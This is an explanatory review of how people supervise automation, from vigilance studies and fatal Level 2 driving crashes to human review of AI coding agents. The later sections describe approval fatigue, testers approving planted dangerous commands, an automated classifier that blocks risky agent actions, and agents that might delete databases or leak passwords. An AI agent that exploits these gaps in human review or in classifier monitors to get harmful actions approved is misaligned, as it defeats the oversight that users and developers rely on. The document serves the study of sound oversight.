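In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied what people check before they follow a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded which readings they checked. Some did not check enough to discover the error. Others looked at the readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The researchers suggested that some of this second group had discounted the contradiction, while others had looked at the readings without taking them in.

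Wrong advice from an aid can therefore lead operators to not look at the relevant information, to look without noticing it, or to notice it and dismiss it. These failures also occur without an aid. Making people open the relevant display would address only the first. The other two are hard to tell apart because the record is the same whether a person noticed a reading and dismissed it or looked at it without noticing what it showed.

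In 2015, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the effects of wrong and missing advice from an automated aid. Participants used the aid in a process-control simulation. It was correct for several trials in a row, then without warning gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. A missing diagnosis made participants slower and somewhat less accurate, but a wrong one reduced their accuracy much more.

Wrong advice was thus the more harmful failure in that experiment, but the result may not apply to a fault detector that fails to raise an alarm. People can tell when a diagnosis is missing and that they have to work it out themselves. But a detector that misses a fault gives the same output as it would if the system were working normally, so the operator has no reason to start looking.

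## How drivers watch partly automated cars and take back control

A partly automated car can head for an obstacle without warning the driver, because it can warn only about things it has detected. The automation steers and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver has to watch the road and step in when the automation makes a mistake. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this arrangement Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals. Experiments that time how fast people respond to a takeover request are therefore weak evidence about Level 2, where drivers may have to notice the problem without one.

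Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Above 65 mph, the cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system might still react, but Ford told investigators not to expect it to at highway speed in the dark. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph limit, and a driver could use BlueCruise for months without learning about it because cars rarely stop in the middle of a fast highway.

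### Watching instead of deciding

An operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what a system is doing after passively watching it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and the amount of control they kept varied. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide without it.

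Endsley and Kiris studied situation awareness, which, as Gouraud and colleagues explain, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed, and people lost less awareness when they kept more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss.

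People who monitor automation seem most likely to be slow to take over because they haven't been working through the decisions themselves, although automation can also erode their skills and change the feedback they get, and either could slow a decision. If this explanation is correct, someone can watch conscientiously and still be slow to take over. Young and Stanton inferred from their simulator test that attentional capacity shrinks, but this explanation would not require that.

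Gouraud and colleagues describe two studies in which air traffic controllers had similar trouble. Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers were poor at detecting conflicts in recorded traffic that they could only watch. Willems and Truitt found that controllers who only monitored were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and recalled less of it as it grew heavier.

### From a cue to stable control

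To take over a car, a driver has to notice a cue, look at the right thing, understand what it means, act, and bring the car under stable control. A delay at any of these steps leaves less time for the rest.

Drivers may take over without a prompt from the car. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's driver-assistance software, on why they had taken over. One said they hadn't seen an object in the road until their fiancé pointed it out, and would otherwise have hit it. Another had to brake and grab the wheel because the car was about to drive into a building.

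*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarizes evidence that in hands-off Level 2 driving, people's gaze scatters more widely, and they look less at the center of the road and at areas that matter for safety. If a driver is looking in the wrong place, an alert that only signals danger may be too vague, and one that directs the driver's eyes to a particular place could save time.

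*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that even when drivers watch the road, they look farther ahead if the car is steering itself. This may be because drivers who steer can predict the car's path from their own movements, while those who don't steer need to look farther ahead to check where the car is going. Looking farther ahead might help them spot a distant obstacle, but it also means they are no longer using their gaze to guide their steering.

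Understanding what is happening may take longer than finding the obstacle. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers need time to regain situation awareness, and that a sudden failure may not leave them enough. They can put their hands back on the wheel much faster. Before one of the fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, BlueCruise twice alerted the driver to do so, and both times the car registered his grip within two seconds. Those times measure how quickly he responded to the alerts, which he could have done without knowing anything about the traffic.

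Drivers may control the car poorly for a while after they start to take over. Takeover time does not capture this if it is measured only to the first touch of the wheel. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which Navarro and colleagues had people avoid an obstacle, either while driving manually or after automatic steering. Those who had to take over from the automation swerved farther to the side and had less time left before a collision.

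Fatigue probably makes drivers slower to take back control. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a study by Körber and colleagues in which people monitored an automated driving simulator. Their pupils shrank as the drive went on, they reported more mind wandering at the end, and they responded more slowly to unusual sounds, though the slowing was only a general trend. Responding to a sound is also much simpler than avoiding a crash.

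### Seeing the obstacle and not acting

Victor and colleagues tested whether making drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel is enough to ensure that they act when the automation does not. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports their three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to deal with because the automation did not.

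Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road ahead and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also told drivers about the system's limitations and their responsibility to supervise it. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the crash count (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. The other 55 avoided a crash (Ljung Aust, 2020, *How do we know the driver is in the loop*).

With a sample of 76 drivers, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 19 and 39 percent. Even 19 percent would be an alarming rate for drivers who were doing what safety campaigns ask.

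Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. The car had handled everything for half an hour, so they presumably waited for it to handle this too, and by the time they could tell that it wouldn't, it was too late to avoid a crash. Some drivers may instead have looked at the object without noticing it, as in inattentional blindness, but they had little else to look at and it was directly in their path.

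The test track may have encouraged this. People know that researchers try not to injure participants, so a driver might reasonably have assumed that the car would stop or that the obstacle was harmless. A garbage bag isn't very frightening either. But drivers on public roads also have reason to expect their car to brake, since it usually does.

One of the Full Self-Driving users had the opposite expectation. While waiting to turn right, this driver saw a woman at a crosswalk and thought the car was going to try to hit her. When the light changed, the car turned toward her. The driver was prepared because the software had evidently made enough mistakes for the driver to distrust it. This is only an anecdote from someone who took over successfully, but it fits the experiments in which people monitored automation better when its reliability varied.

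### What drivers do with the spare attention

Naturalistic studies record people on ordinary journeys, whereas drivers in an experiment know they are being studied, and half an hour is too short for a habit to form. In studies reviewed by the NTSB, Reagan and colleagues found, in 2021 and again in 2025, that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more with Level 2 automation on than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney, and later Morando and colleagues, found that drivers' average and most extreme glances away from the road were also longer with the automation on.

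The automation may not cause all of these differences. Drivers decide when to switch it on, and they may do so mostly on easy stretches of road where they would have glanced at their phones anyway. A fair comparison needs the same drivers, with the automation on and off, on similar roads in similar traffic.

Reagan and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by comparing two generations of automation from the same manufacturer. The later one could steer for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time on other activities. Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency would predict this result, which means that improving a car's steering can make drivers supervise it less well.

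Drivers seem to be aware that they do other things more often when the automation is on. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do so, and they believed it was safer than doing the same things while driving by hand. Trust probably contributes. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, while those with low trust scanned the road and mirrors more often and found the drive more demanding. Neither finding shows that trust came first, because watching videos without crashing also gives drivers a reason to trust the car.

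If reliance grows this way, it should take weeks or months, and the most useful drivers to study would be those who have driven the same roads many times without incident.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's operator had completed her route 73 times with the automation on. The car was a prototype, not a Level 2 car that people can buy. Uber paid the operator to supervise it, so she had a stronger duty to watch than an ordinary driver and was not travelling for her own purposes.

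NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

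The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. On an earlier pass over the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. This time she looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An attentive driver might have missed the woman at first because the car was still coming out of a curve. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, she would have been in plain view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was then 243 feet away and, at the braking rate police measured, needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, a driver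 could have waited about 2.7 seconds. The operator looked up only about one second before impact, too late to react and stop.

Her case therefore provides little evidence about whether passive watching slows people's thinking, because she had no time to think. It is much better evidence of how far attention can stray when a job consists of waiting. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash.

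Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. Five months earlier, it had begun sending out one operator per car instead of two. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators, although it had shown 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Moray and Inagaki's point about blaming operators for poor design applies here, although watching a television show is not compatible with any reasonable schedule of checks.

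### Two hands-free crashes and the cameras that missed them

Carmakers now commonly point a camera at the driver. In the BlueCruise cars that the NTSB investigated, the camera sat on the steering column, and software worked out where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight, the system gave an alert. If the driver ignored it, more urgent alerts followed, and eventually the car braked. But looking at the windshield for just 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count.

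On February 24, 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking, died. Another car had just swerved out of the way, much as the lead vehicle did on Victor and colleagues' test track. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station and kept looking at the screen in the middle of the dashboard. The table gives the NTSB's list of his glances, with distances calculated from the car's speed of 74.7 mph.

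| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Distance from the Honda at the start of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 550 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 390 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 350 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 130 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 20 feet |

Full braking from this speed takes about 185 feet, so by his second look at the road he could no longer have stopped in time. His first look left him nearly two seconds to start braking, but it lasted only 0.4 seconds, and the car ahead may still have been hiding the Honda. According to another passage in the NTSB's report, all his looks at the road totaled no more than 0.4 seconds, which would have given him even less chance.

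No single glance at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, which is within the two-second limit that American regulators recommend for in-car devices. The software classed him as attentive the whole time. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash for looking away longer, so the system worked as Ford intended, but the second alert didn't keep his eyes on the road for long.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, has a stricter standard, which requires a system to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. That estimate seems slightly too high, because most of the glance that set off the first alert must have come before those 30 seconds. Whether the European rule would have triggered another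 warning in time depends on how long he looked at the road between alerts, which the car didn't record.

Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The software recorded that her eyes were on the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position and look at a phone held there, the software recorded that he was looking at the road.

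Manufacturers can correct both weaknesses by adding short glances together and by detecting phones. The NTSB asked Ford to do so, and it still considers a camera better than sensors that only check for hands on the wheel. A better camera would not have helped the drivers on Victor and colleagues' track, because they were looking at the obstacle. The cameras in these Fords were also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

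A Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about what Ford designed the system to allow. WardsAuto reports that the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, opened its own investigation.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no performance standard for driver-monitoring cameras when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. NHTSA had presented early results of its research on the cameras in November 2025.

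### What crash data can show

Crash investigations can establish how supervision failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails, because investigators choose serious crashes and don't examine the journeys on which a driver looked up in time.

Since 2021, American carmakers have had to report certain crashes if Level 2 automation was on within 30 seconds of the collision. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other manufacturers had each reported fewer than 10. These counts are a poor measure of relative safety, because a manufacturer that doesn't find out about its crashes looks safer than one that does. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, which is how it learned of 83 percent of its reported cases. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum.

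Even a complete count of crashes would have to be divided by the miles driven with the automation on to give a crash rate. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. In 2026 the NTSB closed the request and rated NHTSA's response unacceptable. Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on limited-access highways, which have no intersections and few pedestrians, so comparing its crash rate with that of all manual driving would make it look safer than it is.

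In 2024, the IIHS avoided the need for those miles by comparing whole vehicles. It found that Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems did not crash less than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. This is probably the best available evidence on whether Level 2 makes driving safer, and it suggests that the benefit is small or absent. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and drivers may not have used the automation much. If they used it for a tenth of their miles, halving the crash rate on those miles would lower their overall rate by only 5 percent, and doubling it would raise the overall rate by 10 percent. A study like this one would have difficulty detecting either change.

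## How people review the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives a goal and chooses its own steps toward it. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and returns finished software. Unlike a driver, who has to watch the road continuously, a person who supervises an AI agent may have nothing to watch for minutes or hours. The person either approves steps when the agent asks or judges the result at the end.

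Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

A pressure gauge shows when the pressure changes, but a faulty program may run, pass its tests and look as tidy as a correct one. The reviewer therefore has to think of a question that would expose the mistake. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51 percent said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

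### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail and that a comment pointed out. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

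They resolved 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from doing nothing. The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
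| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. In 23 tasks, their extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up customers' charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Someone could run it on a dozen ordinary charges and see nothing wrong. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero.

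In five tasks, participants produced the revealing evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suspected the same failure in their experiment.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. In the tasks they resolved, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But finding a defect creates extra work, so the longer times are partly a result of success. Eye movements and heart activity did not reliably distinguish success from failure, which suggests that sensors may not be a reliable way to detect inattentive reviewers.

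The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 9 of 12 in the refund task but only 1 of 12 in a task where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their confidence in the second task still averaged 4.08. Skill seemed to matter, but the groups were small. The six beginners resolved 17 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

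After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. The improvement may have come from learning to review or from learning that the researchers were planting defects. One participant said the performance results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

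### Whether a visible failure restores attention

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and they call the evidence suggestive.

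Another reason for caution is that participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round resolved it 39 percent of the time. If a failure had briefly raised their attention and the effect had then worn off, detection should have returned to about 39 percent, but it fell to 9. To explain that drop, one correct result would have to leave people less careful than if they had not just seen a failure. This is possible, but chance seems at least as likely.

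In earlier interviews with 12 other regular AI users, one described a similar shock and said they had started verifying things again after discovering that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. These interviews can't show how long such effects last either.

### What changes when the signal waits

Another of the 12 interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background. Hart's drone operators filled quiet hours similarly, as did the test-car operator in Tempe before a fatal crash. Looking away from a coding agent is much less risky because the programmer can review the code after the agent finishes. They can read it line by line, run tests, take a break or ask a colleague.

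The findings about momentary lapses apply poorly to code review, because a radar blip disappears but code stays on the screen. A reviewer who loses concentration for ten seconds can reread what they missed. Bainbridge's half-hour limit also matters less, because a reviewer can rest without missing anything.

Research on searching applies better to reviewing an agent's work. A reviewer, like a radiologist, has to decide when to stop looking, and is probably more likely to miss faults when they are rare. A run of good results can make the reviewer complacent, and a check that passes can lead to automation bias. Someone who watches YouTube while the agent works is also out of the loop, so they may take longer to judge the result. A code reviewer can usually work slowly, but may have to reconstruct the agent's reasoning before seeing what is wrong with it.

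In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half said both, so underload doesn't describe supervising agents very well. Agents seem to remove much of the work of writing code but leave people with the tiring job of understanding code they didn't write.

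### Approving actions one at a time

Reviewing the finished code is too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent a password to a website. Coding agents therefore often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Neither figure shows that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who judges each one correctly will approve 97 percent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. But people can reject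 a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so a careful user might well reject a larger share of plans than of permission requests.

A better test of human reviewers is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

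The reliability of agents can't explain this result, because the command was always dangerous. However, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces human approval. The decline over a session may also be partly due to a change in who was still being tested, since people who click through requests quickly reach 50 sooner. Even so, 17 percent is a poor result for people who had only just started. Real users also see far more requests than these testers did. Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

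Salerno and colleagues asked developers about permissions. Of the 107 who answered, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. But 77 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that developers can recognize dangerous requests.

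People who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with permissions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Warning people about the danger therefore seems unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

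Many people eventually stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

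This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). A person can notice that an agent is slow without reading any of its work.

### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Ten months later, the company was close to that target, and reviewing had changed too.

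| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% to 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% to 84% |

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39 percent to 21 percent, while the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the original. Reviewers as a group therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the lower percentage does not mean they became lazy. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before, as one would expect if people have a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review.

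He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is some evidence that the company could manage with less human review, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught problems or because the agents wrote good code. But people only reverse a change after they notice something wrong with it, so the measure leaves out the defects that a hurried reviewer would miss.

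Reviewers may also become more lenient toward agents in particular. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

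Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, since someone who reads every line and finds fewer faults has less to write. Better agents could therefore produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Data from He and colleagues also count against habituation. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Lack of time seems to have been a bigger problem for that company's reviewers than lack of suspicion.

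### Proposals for overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and help users regain an understanding of what the agent has done. They also want employers to train people to recognize fatigue, rotate them and preserve their skills. This is a position paper and does not report a trial of these measures. If pauses come too often, users could easily start clicking through them without checking the agent's work.

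Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and reinspecting work that was approved during a long run of approvals. Rotation, however, can take the review away from the person who knows the code best. Good work by an agent should also lead to long runs of approvals, so a second inspection would mainly help to show whether the approvals were justified.

Software can check routine actions instead. Anthropic's auto mode blocks actions that it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed. In August 2026, the company made it the default for individual and team subscribers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, while the testers blocked 143. But Anthropic doesn't report how often either would have blocked a harmless command in that test, which matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

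Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies to auto mode. The testers had refused only six (5 percent) of the 116 planted commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15 percent of the commands it blocked. Asking the same people to approve whatever the software lets through would therefore add very little protection.

Users could also write rules in advance, when they aren't busy with something else. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Users' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review the actions. People set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide while busy with something else, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreach.

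When actions are reversible, catching mistakes depends less on anyone's attention at a particular moment. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can undo an action. If the user can, approving it is more like reviewing finished code, where a mistake noticed the next day may still be fixable. But a leaked password can't be undone, and somebody still has to notice the mistake.

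Dissanayake and colleagues propose showing reviewers what a passing check does not cover. This addresses the most common problem in their experiment, which was that people checked the wrong things. In the refund task, a note that none of the checks had included a refund might have prompted the right test. The researchers haven't yet tested this approach, and a list of every untested possibility would soon be as tiring to read as the code.

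## What helps people keep watch, and what does not

To help people supervise AI agents, researchers now propose measures such as rotating reviewers and making them pause, both of which are old ideas in human factors. The experimental evidence for such remedies ranges from decent to almost none. Each remedy addresses a particular cause of missed faults, so one that revives a tired operator may not help an operator who has stopped expecting faults.

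### Shorter watches

Mackworth's clock test still provides some of the clearest evidence for rest breaks, because his observers recovered completely after half an hour off. An employer who alternated half-hours of watching and rest would need two people for every post, and they would hand over 15 times in an eight-hour shift. Each time, the person taking over would have to find out what the process had been doing. Mackworth's observers didn't have to do this, because the pointer's earlier movements didn't matter. In a process plant, catching up the way Bainbridge's operators did could take up the whole break.

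The best interval between breaks in a control room is therefore probably longer than half an hour, but nobody has established what it is. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, point out that the field has no agreed limits based on vigilance research for how long a person should monitor without stopping. A break also doesn't change what the operator expects. Someone who comes back rested still knows the plant has run for a year without a fault, so they have little reason to check it often.

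Employers could put two people on the same watch. If each independently catches 80 percent of faults, together they catch 96 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50 percent, together they catch 75 percent, less than the 80 percent one person would catch alone. Sharpe and colleagues raise this risk for teams that work alongside AI monitoring tools, and say very little research addresses it.

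They also report that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can substantially reduce the vigilance decrement but not eliminate it. They suspect that the drugs slow the decline without raising the level a person can sustain, but acknowledge that the data can't settle this.

### Pay and other incentives

In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people's performance declined over a long task. When the researchers then told them that the time remaining depended on how well they did, their accuracy and their pupils' response to the task both returned to the level of the first blocks. But the reward was the chance to leave early, which an employer can hardly offer a night operator.

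Employers can offer operators money for reporting faults, and the size of the reward and the penalty affects how sure an operator needs to be before reporting. Suppose an employer pays $10 for every real fault reported and deducts 10 cents for every false report. If an operator thinks an odd reading has a probability p of being a real fault, reporting it earns an average of 10p dollars in rewards and loses an average of 0.10(1 − p) dollars in deductions. The operator therefore gains money on average by reporting whenever p is above about 1 percent. If the employer raises the deduction to $10, the operator gains only when p is above 50 percent.

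Payments like these could correct an overly strict response criterion, but they would also lead to more false reports. They would do less about lapses, because an operator who isn't looking won't see an odd reading. They also depend on faults occurring. If a machine fails once every two and a half years, the next $10 is too far off to affect how closely an operator watches it on a given evening.

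### Added tasks and reminders

Giving a bored operator a second task can take attention away from monitoring, as the joystick and fuel tasks did in the 1993 flight simulation.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested an added task that was part of the job. They used a similar simulation and analyzed data from 36 students. Half could press a key to hand the tracking task to the computer for ten seconds whenever they wanted. Each of the others had the same schedule of switches as one of these students but could not control it.

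Choosing when to use the automation added to the students' work. Those who had the choice rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for the others, and made 43 percent larger errors with the fuel. They detected 88.8 percent of the failures on the gauges, compared with 81.7 percent for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. All of these students already had three tasks, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who has none. A small task within the system might do that operator more good than harm, but there is little evidence for this.

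Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested reminders, which are less demanding than tasks. They modeled the reminders on the frequent checks of the second-best performer in Hart's experiment. Nine students each took part in two sessions, and in one of them they heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones, at a rate that rose and fell over the four hours. Scores were lower with the chimes, though not significantly.

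The students were at least partly watching the mission 88 percent of the time. The chimes sounded on a fixed schedule, so most of them must have reached students who were already watching. Some students said the chimes confused them because they couldn't see why the system was prompting them to pay attention.

The chimes may have helped the least attentive student, who was distracted for 31 percent of that session. His attention tended to rise and fall with the number of chimes, but with nine people, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one would show a significant correlation by luck. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but only because the other students did worse with them. His own score was also lower with the chimes, though that was also his first session. The study gives a fairly good reason not to send reminders to attentive people,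 and only a hint that they help distracted ones. A system that responds only when someone looks away, as driver-monitoring cameras are supposed to, would avoid some needless reminders.

### Training with failures, and planted faults

Operators may need to see automation fail before they monitor it well. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked an aid more thoroughly than people who were only warned that it could be wrong.

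Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* describes a second experiment, with 24 people, in which the aid missed faults during training instead. Those who experienced these misses relied less on the aid's alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check its diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

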